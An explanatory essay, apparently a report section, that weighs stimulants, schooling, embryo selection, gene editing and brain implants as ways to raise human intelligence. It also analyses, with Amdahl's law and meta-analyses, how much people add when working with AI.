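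Bowman and colleagues tested single doses at the high end of medical practice, so regular users on lower doses might do better. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) had 39 chess players play timed games against a computer after taking methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo. The drugs didn't clearly improve overall results, because players thought for longer and lost more games on time. When those games were excluded, players scored better on methylphenidate and modafinil. Participants deliberated longer in both experiments, but this improved their decisions only in chess. Stimulants also make dull work more bearable. Students on methylphenidate rated mathematical exercises as more interesting, according to the review *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*. Someone who studies for longer as a result may learn more without becoming cleverer.

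### Schooling

There is stronger evidence that longer schooling raises intelligence than that any pill or exercise does. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people. The underlying studies used three methods to separate the effect of schooling on intelligence from the tendency of clever children to stay in school.

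| Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with more and less education, adjusted for an earlier test | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

One study of legal changes used a Norwegian reform that added two years of compulsory school at different times in different districts. Military tests of the young men affected showed a gain of about 3.7 IQ points per extra year of school. The figure of 5.2 points is the least reliable guide to adult ability, because nobody had followed those children into adulthood and many of their tests covered material taught in class. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants linked to longer education as a kind of natural experiment, and reports a gain of 0.16 standard deviations per year,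 or about 2.4 points.

The estimated gain from higher education has since shrunk. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, point out that a childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the head start that future university students already had. The rest looks like an effect of university. They corrected for this, and for the crude scale of the adult test, in a British cohort born in 1970 that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had also used. The estimate fell to 0.4 points per year, or 1.6 points for a four-year degree, compared with 4.8 at the earlier rate.

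It is also unclear whether education raises *g*, the common factor behind different mental tests, or only particular skills. Most of the studies used separate tests, such as vocabulary or reasoning, rather than an estimate of *g*. When Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this in a group of elderly Scots, education seemed to have improved particular skills and not *g*. Those skills are still worth having, but countries that keep most people in school until 18 already have much of this gain, and another year of school would probably add less than the first.

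### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Parents have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Doctors collect eggs from the woman and fertilise them in a laboratory, which is ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). After several days of growth, technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Software turns the result into a polygenic score, a weighted sum of many genetic variants:

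score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

Each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2). Each weight *w* comes from studies of hundreds of thousands of adults and reflects how much higher or lower people with that variant tend to score. The parents then rank the embryos and transfer the top one to the womb.

How much this adds on average depends on how many embryos there are and how far their predicted scores differ:

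expected gain = expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws × SD of predicted scores among siblings

SD of predicted scores among siblings = 15 × *r* × √½

Here *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. The factor √½, about 0.71, appears because parents can select only on the genetic variation among siblings, which comes from the shuffling of chromosomes in each egg and sperm. This is half of the genetic variation in a population, and the other half lies between families.

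Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score correlates 0.4 with IQ. The embryos' predicted IQs then have an SD of 15 × 0.4 × 0.71, or about 4.2 points. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so choosing the embryo with the highest score gives an average gain of 1.54 × 4.2, or about 6.5 points, over choosing one at random. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of embryos and for a weaker and a stronger score.

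| Embryos | Expected maximum (SDs) | Gain at *r* = 0.21 | Gain at *r* = 0.4 | Gain at *r* = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

The two outer columns of gains correspond to the best-known estimates. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assumed that predicted scores would have an SD of 7.5 points among siblings, which requires a score that accounts for half of the variation in IQ (a correlation of 0.71). Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), used a score of the kind then available, which accounted for 4.3% of the variation. They simulated embryos from the genomes of Greek men and found a gain of about 3 points with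 ten embryos and 2.5 with five. Both estimates treat selection the same way but differ in the quality of the score, and a better score increases the gain far more than extra embryos do.

Real couples gain less than the formula suggests. A typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos that can be tested, and some of them never lead to a birth. If each of the five has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try them from highest score to lowest, the average gain among couples who have a child falls from 4.9 points to about 2.8.

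Individual results also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case in which average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that accounts for 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but 95% of such children should fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four below 100. They also looked at height in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reported that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

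### What companies claim and what holds within families

In 2019 the American company Genomic Prediction screened embryos for very low predicted IQ but would not help parents select for high IQ. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* reports that the company's co-founder, Stephen Hsu, expected the public to demand selection for high IQ and another company to offer it if his did not. By 2025 other companies, including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, had begun offering it.

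Much of what these companies advertise concerns health. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that most customers' children gain one to four years of healthy life. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says the technology is ready for use, but supports this with scores for 17 diseases, which are not evidence about intelligence.

Polygenic scores for intelligence need their own test, and it has to compare siblings. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that scores can explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, but that most studies compare unrelated people. In those studies, a score can predict well by picking up family advantages. Siblings grow up with the same parents, so a score that still predicts differences between them is probably detecting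 effects of their own genes.

Herasight's researchers ran this comparison on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Their score had a standardised effect of 0.41 on a reasoning test among people in general and 0.36 between siblings, so most of the effect remained. The test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so its results are imprecise. Correcting for this raises the sibling figure to 0.46, and combining it with a smaller American sample gives about 0.45. Using 0.45 as *r* in the formula, choosing among ten embryos would gain 7.3 points and choosing among five would gain 5.6. Without the correction for test error, the gain from ten embryos would be 5.8 points.

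This is a large improvement on the scores of 2019, but outsiders cannot fully check it. The company kept its method for building the score secret for commercial reasons, and one peer reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it disclosed the details. The researchers did repeat the analysis with a weaker score built from public data, and much of that score's effect also remained when they compared siblings. Another group that year found that the effect shrank more within families.

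The critics' numbers are closer to the company's than the tone of the dispute suggests. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a newsletter post, used 14% as the upper limit on the variation that any score of this type could explain within families. It calculated a gain of 6 points from choosing among ten embryos and judged this "not very effective", since one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. That comparison is a little unfair to selection, because random test error cancels out over many children and a gain of 6 points would not. The post is strongest on how little anyone understands the scores. In UK Biobank, for example, variants linked to higher test results when a child carries them tended to go with lower results when only the parents carried them, and nobody has a convincing explanation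 for this.

Side effects are the other worry. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by the group behind the 2019 estimate, warns that genetic variants linked to high IQ also tend to raise the risk of anorexia and autism. Herasight's researchers checked 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable associations, including fewer symptoms of attention disorder and slightly fewer autistic traits. But the children were nine or ten, too young for most cases of anorexia to have appeared, and the study compared children from different families rather than siblings. The genetic score also works less well for people without European ancestry. Its effect was about a third smaller in African Americans, which would cut a gain of 7.3 IQ points to under 5.

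In *Why embryo selection for polygenic traits is wrong*, the genomic scientist Birney (2019) argues that no laboratory should start offering embryo selection for these traits without broad agreement in society. He also objects that scores built to study populations may not be safe for choosing between embryos.

Adult outcomes are more relevant to competition than test results. The highest-scoring of ten embryos has a polygenic score about 1.1 population SDs above its siblings' average. Between siblings in UK Biobank, each SD of the score was associated with 0.15 SDs more education and 0.10 SDs more family income. Selecting among ten embryos would therefore add about 0.17 SDs of education and 0.11 SDs of income, and it would not noticeably change happiness. The effect at the extremes could be larger. If every couple's children in a population gained 6.5 IQ points, the share of people above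 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 195.

Unlike the effect of a drug, the gain from genetic selection passes to the next generation, which can select again. The gains therefore add up, but only by a few IQ points per generation.

### Iterated selection and gene editing

Several proposals would fit many rounds of selection, or the equivalent, into a single generation. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from other selected embryos, and choose again from the resulting embryos. Each round would take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of picking the best of ten might add up to 65 IQ points.

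The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Biologists have made mouse eggs and sperm this way and produced healthy young from them. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs grew to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

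The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed ways of making people much more intelligent in a post on the forum LessWrong, prefers to skip the intermediate embryos. In his proposal, called iterated meiotic selection, technicians would induce meiosis, the division that shuffles chromosomes and halves their number, in cells in a dish, then keep the best results, fuse them and repeat. He guesses that this could shift the score by more than 10 SDs in a few months for around $100,000, once someone has learned to induce meiosis in cells that grow in culture. He considers the main bottleneck to be the chemical marks that determine which genes are active in a fertilised egg. Cells from a dish have the wrong marks, which would prevent an embryo from developing properly, and nobody yet knows how to reset them reliably.

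Gene editing would change the variants directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited at one gene in an attempt to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. Suppose that 10,000 equally common variants of equal effect together explain 16% of the variation in IQ. Each favourable copy would then add about 0.08 points, and 100 successful edits would add between 8 and 9 points. Some variants matter more than others, so an editor could start with those. But many variants in a polygenic score only tend to be inherited along with a nearby variant that does affect intelligence, and editing them would achieve nothing. Every additional edit also adds a chance of damage elsewhere in the DNA, or of an embryo in which only some cells carry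 the change.

Editing the genes in adults' brain cells could in principle raise intelligence without the wait for a new generation. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used a custom-made editor to correct a single faulty DNA letter in a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease. That treatment had to reach the liver, which readily takes up particles from the blood. To raise intelligence, an editor would have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons and make many changes in each. Many of the relevant genes also act while the brain is growing and are no longer active in adults. For these reasons, Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, far less than he expects from changes made before birth.

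### A target seven standard deviations above average

His goal is a large number of people 7 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205, because he thinks humans alive now cannot solve the philosophical problems posed by advanced AI in the time available. In a normal distribution, about one person in 780 billion would score that high, and 780 billion is several times the number of humans who have ever been born.

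Benson-Tilsen argues that geneticists already know enough about which genomes to aim for. A public genetic score explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which implies a correlation of more than a third. Shifting the score by 10 SDs should then raise IQ by 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. By the same reasoning, raising IQ by 7 SDs would take a shift of 21 SDs in the score, or about 16 with a score as good as Herasight's. He labels the numbers in his survey's summary table as made up.

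There are enough variants for shifts of that size. If *m* variants have equally strong effects and the two versions of each are equally common, a genome with the favourable version of every one lies √(2*m*) SDs above the average score. With 1,000 variants, that is about 45 SDs. Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up that far from the average.

Within the ordinary range, the effects of genetic variants seem to add up. Simple sums predict about as well as more complicated models, and Herasight's researchers found no sign that their score worked differently in richer or poorer families. Breeding suggests that many traits can also be pushed far beyond the ordinary range. Since 1896, agronomists in Illinois have selected maize for its oil content and raised it from about 5% to about 20%, well above that of any plant in the original field. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens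 of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much.

But modern meat chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to ration the parent birds' food to keep them fertile. A brain built from extreme versions of thousands of genes might have comparable faults, as one would expect from Algernon's law. Breeders also raise and measure the animals in every generation, discard the sickly ones and correct their predictions, whereas iterated selection in a dish would go through the equivalent of many generations without a single person growing up, so an error in the weights could accumulate unnoticed. The scores would also become less accurate, because each reshuffling separates some markers from the variants that affect intelligence.

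The target is also hard to define, because test-makers have nobody with an IQ of 205 to study. An additive model can produce that number, but no observation could show whether the person would be a far better philosopher than anyone now living or only faster at the puzzles used to set the model's weights.

A gain of 3 SDs would take the child of average parents to an IQ of 145. Some people already score that high, and most of them are healthy. Additive prediction is much more believable for this gain than for larger ones, because the child's genome would only need to resemble those of people who exist. Anyone wanting to go further could first let these children grow up and study them, which would add about two decades to each step.

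## Joining human minds to computers and AI assistants

Someone with an IQ of 145 still has only two hands and reads a few hundred words a minute. Supporters of brain implants hope to overcome such limits in adults alive today by linking their brains directly to computers. So far, implants have restored abilities that patients had lost. Whether they could extend the abilities of healthy people depends partly on what the devices detect.

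### From electrode to word

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. For most implants, a surgeon places electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The motor cortex often still works in paralysed people, so it produces spikes when they try to move a hand, even though the signal never reaches the muscles. Academic trials have mostly used small grids of stiff needles, while Neuralink uses flexible threads. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a robot sewed such threads into the brain of the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024.

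Electronics then count the spikes at each electrode many times a second. To calibrate the system, the user tries to follow a moving cursor, so that each set of counts comes with a known intention. A simple decoder turns later counts into movement with a weighted sum:

horizontal speed = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is an electrode's count minus its usual level. If the neurons near one electrode fire faster when the user tries to move right, calibration gives that electrode a positive weight *w*. Another sum gives the vertical speed. The user watches the cursor and corrects its path, as with a mouse. Newer decoders use neural networks instead of these sums.

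Decoding typing or speech requires software to distinguish more categories of brain signal. In a typing system described by Mass General Brigham, the user looks at a picture of a keyboard on which each letter is matched to moving one finger up or down or curling it, and attempts those movements. A speech implant records from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. Software estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting, and a language model selects the likeliest sentence. If the sounds fit both "I need my pills" and "I knead my bills", the model will select the first.

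The review *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* points out that Neuralink's product, Telepathy, infers actions such as moving a cursor or selecting a letter. None of this is mind reading in the usual sense, despite the product's name.

### What patients have gained

The longest test of a speech implant at home involved Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he used the device for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right. In daily life, he rated 92% of his sentences as at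 least mostly correct, a looser but more realistic measure. He could also correct mistakes by moving a cursor with the same implant, according to *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, from the US National Institutes of Health.

Earlier speech implants were about as fast but much less accurate. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes two that reached 62 and 78 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong. Implants that decode hand movements are slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares the finger-typing system, which two people tried, with an earlier one that decoded attempted handwriting. The table gives the best result for each method, and each implant result comes from one person.

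| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted handwriting | 18 | not comparable |
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.6% |
| Implant, attempted speech, 2023 (electrodes in the brain) | 62 | 23.8% |
| Implant, attempted speech, 2023 (electrodes on its surface) | 78 | 25% |
| Implant, attempted speech, 2026 | 56 | under 1% in tests |
| Expert typing by hand | 120 | |
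| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | |

Researchers often score cursor control by how quickly a person can pick out squares on a grid:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

Here *N* is the number of squares. On a 900-square grid, each correct selection counts for 9.8 bits, so someone who makes one selection per second without mistakes scores 9.8 bits per second.

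Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, reports that several Neuralink participants reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people average with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by linking letters to ten imagined fingers. By January 2026 the company had 21 participants, and no regulator had approved the device for general use. Most of what outsiders know about these results comes from company posts and trial registrations, so they deserve less confidence than Harrell's.

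Neuralink has also begun testing speech. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant phoned his wife through the implant and gave instructions to Grok, an AI agent that carried out tasks on his computer. The features were prototypes that one person had tried, and Neuralink had published no figures for their speed or accuracy. A competitor, Paradromics, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used its implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

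Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It plans to use ultrasound and molecules that interact with neurons instead of putting electrodes in brain tissue. Existing ultrasound methods detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity, and the skull blurs the signal. Griggs and colleagues (2023) used ultrasound to decode which of up to eight directions a monkey was planning to move in. Identifying one of eight directions conveys at most three bits, and each decoding took seconds. Merge Labs will need its new molecules to improve greatly on that rate.

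All the implant patients had lost an ability, so the right comparison for them is with what they could do just before getting the implant. Arbaugh, for example, had tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. A healthy person already has hands and a voice and, based on the figures in the table, would be slower with an implant. They would also have to undergo brain surgery and depend on the manufacturer for years. The main makers of one earlier type of implant, for the retina, went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes.

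Devices worn outside the skull don't require surgery, but they pick up a much poorer signal. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a headband selected targets at 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, versus 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

Evidence on implants is also limited. The scoping review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (2025) found only 15 studies of communication through electrodes in the cortex, covering 29 cases, all patients with severe paralysis. Nobody has yet measured how such an implant would affect a healthy person's thinking.

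### Whether a faster connection would make a faster mind

Elon Musk founded Neuralink with healthy people in mind. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018. He argued that fingers are too slow for people to live in symbiosis with AI. His argument depends on thoughts forming much faster than anyone can type or say them. If they do, a direct connection between brain and computer would let people communicate them faster.

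To test this assumption, Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) collected measurements of how fast people process information when they type, play games or memorise things. An expert typist produces two words a second, or about ten letters. Each letter carries only about one bit of information, because readers can often guess the next letter in English text. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second.

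A typist's fingers might limit their speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so each one carries about 65 bits of information. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65 / 5.5, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the main limit, turning should take much longer.

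Zheng and Meister's figure of about 10 bits per second for humans is a rough average. The rates in their table range from 5 for memorising binary digits to between 28 and 45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. On their measure, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 4.7 bits per second and comfortable speech to about 13. An implant that matched the fastest rate in the table would be five times as fast as an expert typist. That would be welcome, but far short of the thousandfold gains that talk of merging with AI suggests. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

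The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks, but he thinks that counting unconscious control, as in walking, could give a much higher figure (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Unconscious control matters more for a robotic leg than for keeping up with AI in science or business, which depends on deliberate thought. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that every measurement came from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans might exist that no test has detected. He doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have kept similar frequencies, perhaps because brains evolved to control muscles that work at similar speeds.

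Reading more from the brain also picks up things the person never meant to express. As Jiang points out, a word may be active in the language areas because the person is about to say it, or because they considered it and decided against it. Someone has to confirm which, and that takes time. Better prediction can reduce the number of choices a user has to make, but the user still has to make the remaining ones.

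In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who heads Paradromics, defends implants with many electrodes by comparing them to a speed camera. A number plate takes only a few dozen bits to transmit, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it. Similarly, a decoder may need a lot of raw data to recover a slow stream of decisions accurately. Angle also argues that people want to feel they are moving a limb themselves, not just to have a robot carry out their orders. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but not to expect faster thinking. Angle himself thinks more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster, and his view carries some weight because his company would profit from the opposite conclusion.

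Getting information into the brain is harder still. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that screens already move information from the internet into the brain. The visual system takes in words very well. To do better than reading, an implant would have to connect new facts to a person's existing beliefs and skills in a form the brain could use, and nobody knows what that form is.

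Today's devices for writing to the brain are far simpler. A few paralysed people have felt touch when a current stimulated their sensory cortex, and the sensation helped them control a robotic arm. Zheng and Meister wrote that all recipients of retinal implants remained legally blind, but Holz and colleagues (2025) have since reported meaningfully sharper central vision in 26 of 32 people a year after they received a newer chip. Both findings are about restoring a sense, so they provide little evidence about whether a device could load knowledge into the brain.

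Skills such as playing the piano are harder to copy, because they depend on a particular person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone with different hands would not make that person a pianist. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it.

The neurologist Serruya (2015), in *As we may think and be*, hopes for a new language that would link brain states directly to items and functions in a computer, rather than for greater speed. Even so, he expects the brain's limits on attention and multitasking to constrain such a link. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador went further when he told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought.

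Better AI also makes the connection less important, because an agent that can guess what its user wants needs only a short instruction. Ashby's man with the two plumbers likewise needed only one bit to set off a much larger search. A person who can direct a day's work with one sentence would save only a few seconds by using an implant.

### Why the human part of a hybrid shrinks

The brain itself may be more of a constraint than its connection to the computer. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that there would be no point in joining them. The biological part would be so insignificant that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, made the same argument and expected the connection to keep people level with AI for only a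 couple of extra decades.

If the brain and the machine in a hybrid start out equally powerful and the machine's power doubles every year, the brain's share of the total falls from half to about 0.1% after ten years and about one part in a million after twenty.

A small share of the processing need not mean little influence. Ashby's workman supplied one ten-thousandth of the power he controlled and still decided what it was used for. But when a person has to make the decisions, the machine has to wait for them. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out what such waiting costs in 1967, in connection with programs that only partly benefit from extra processors:

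speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that the machine does, measured by how long it would take a person, and *s* is how many times faster the machine does it. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, and a machine can do 90 hours of that work a thousand times faster, but the other ten hours need human judgement. The job then takes 10.09 hours, which is 9.9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the ten hours of human work, so the job can never be done more than ten times faster. A rival machine that worked a thousand times faster than a person and needed no human judgement would finish the job in six minutes.

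| Human share of the work | Speed-up if the machine is 10 times faster | If it is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling | Ceiling if the human works twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Making the person twice as fast would double the ceiling in every row, but nobody knows how to double the speed of human judgement. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling tenfold, and may only require deciding to check less of the machine's work. A hybrid under competitive pressure would therefore tend to hand over more and more to the machine, leaving the person with the negligible role that de Garis predicted.

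The same formula shows why faster typing would speed up work so little. If someone spends a fifth of the working day entering text and instructions, an implant that made this instantaneous would let them finish their work 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as fast.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size in which each step depends on the one before, but much work is more flexible. A manager can make one decision while subordinates carry out others, and a large project may need few more decisions than a small one. If a 10,000-hour project needed only ten hours of human direction, the maximum speedup would be a thousandfold. The person would then have to trust many results without reading them, so getting around the limit this way also reduces the human's role.

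Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, applies a similar limit to consent. In his model, a decision is a person's own only if their brain does the processing that makes it valid, and information cannot pass between brain and machine faster than the brain can handle it. The amount a person can really decide is therefore limited, however powerful the machine becomes. This conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, but they are plausible and describe fairly well what happens when someone approves a contract too long to read.

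### An extension built like a brain

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the dilution argument depends on what engineers attach to the brain. A program very unlike a brain could change how the original brain works, and perhaps what the person values. But an artificial extension with the same basic architecture might gradually integrate with the brain, so that the person would think with both parts and remain roughly human. The two halves of an ordinary brain already work together as one mind, and nobody asks how much the left hemisphere contributed. It would likewise make little sense to ask how much the "human part" of the extended brain contributed.

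The example also shows how far off such an extension is. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's hemispheres, and the two sides develop together from before birth. By comparison, Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes.

Living tissue might integrate more easily. Kitamura considers brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He assumes that doctors could add them without limit and that the risk to the person's identity grows with the amount of tissue. Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, where the tissue connected with its surroundings and responded when the researchers touched the rats' whiskers. Stimulating the tissue could also influence the rats' behavior. The experiment shows that added tissue can join a young brain's circuits, but not that it makes an animal cleverer or that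 an adult human brain would accept it as readily.

Neither kind of extension would clearly keep a hybrid competitive with AI. Added neurons would work at the speed of ordinary neurons. An electronic extension could run faster but would have to wait for the biological part, as in Amdahl's law. Anyone able to build an electronic part that thinks like a human brain could avoid that wait by running it without the biological part. Brain-like extensions therefore address the fear that a hybrid would stop being human better than the fear that it would lose to AI.

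### What people add to AI

People already work with AI through screens and keyboards, and their results are the closest available test of how a mind joined to a computer would perform. The first evidence came from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, organised a match in which he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the computers cancelled much of his advantage and the match was drawn 3–3.

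Players later called such human–computer teams centaurs. In a 2005 online tournament, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer mattered more than the strength of either the player or the computer. Many writers on the future of work repeated this conclusion, but it no longer holds in chess, because engines are now so much stronger than any human that overruling one is usually a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly all top games end in draws.

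*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether this holds elsewhere by pooling 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

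In the experiments behind this average, people and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

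People helped in the first case because they could tell when to trust the AI. If the two partners' errors were independent, someone who always knew which of them was right would have reached 1 − 0.45 × 0.27, or 88%, on the hotel reviews. The team had the information it needed to beat the AI but could not use it. A person who has the last word improves on an AI only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *m*

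where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *m* is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Suppose the person corrects half of the errors. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the person helps as long as they spoil fewer than 18% of its right answers. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, they must spoil fewer than about 0.5%. As the AI improves, a checker has to become much more careful just to avoid doing harm.

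Most of the pooled experiments used older AI systems and asked people to choose among fixed answers. In the few that involved creating something, such as text or images, human-AI combinations did better than in decision tasks, but their gain over the human or AI alone, whichever was better, was not statistically significant.

Trials with chatbots have mostly fitted the pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult questions about how to treat patients. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In the group's 2024 trial on diagnosis, GPT-4 barely helped the doctors who used it, but alone it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

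Members of the public did worse. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the replies. A faster connection to the chatbot would not have helped them, since they did not know which details mattered. Newer models may be better at asking for those details.

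AI tools can slow people down as well as make them less accurate. In 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools, partly because they had to write instructions and check the results. Yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools probably did save time, but METR could not measure how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

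People still contribute to accuracy when their mistakes differ from the AI's. Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a statistical rule to combine doctors' and language models' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases, so no doctor had to decide when to overrule a model. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups made up only of doctors or only of models, because when the doctors missed the right diagnosis, the models often found it, and vice versa.

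Dividing the work between people and software can also help. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, software sorted the X-rays of more than 50,000 women by risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists examined the highest-risk X-rays, and one examined the rest. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than under the usual practice of two for every woman, and they found more cancers. Slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under the usual practice. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how much the remaining human readings contributed.

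A person may also know things that the AI does not, such as a patient's circumstances or what a client wants, and somebody has to choose the goal. These contributions need not disappear as AI improves, but they leave the user giving instructions rather than being an equal partner in the thinking.

### Losing the skill to check

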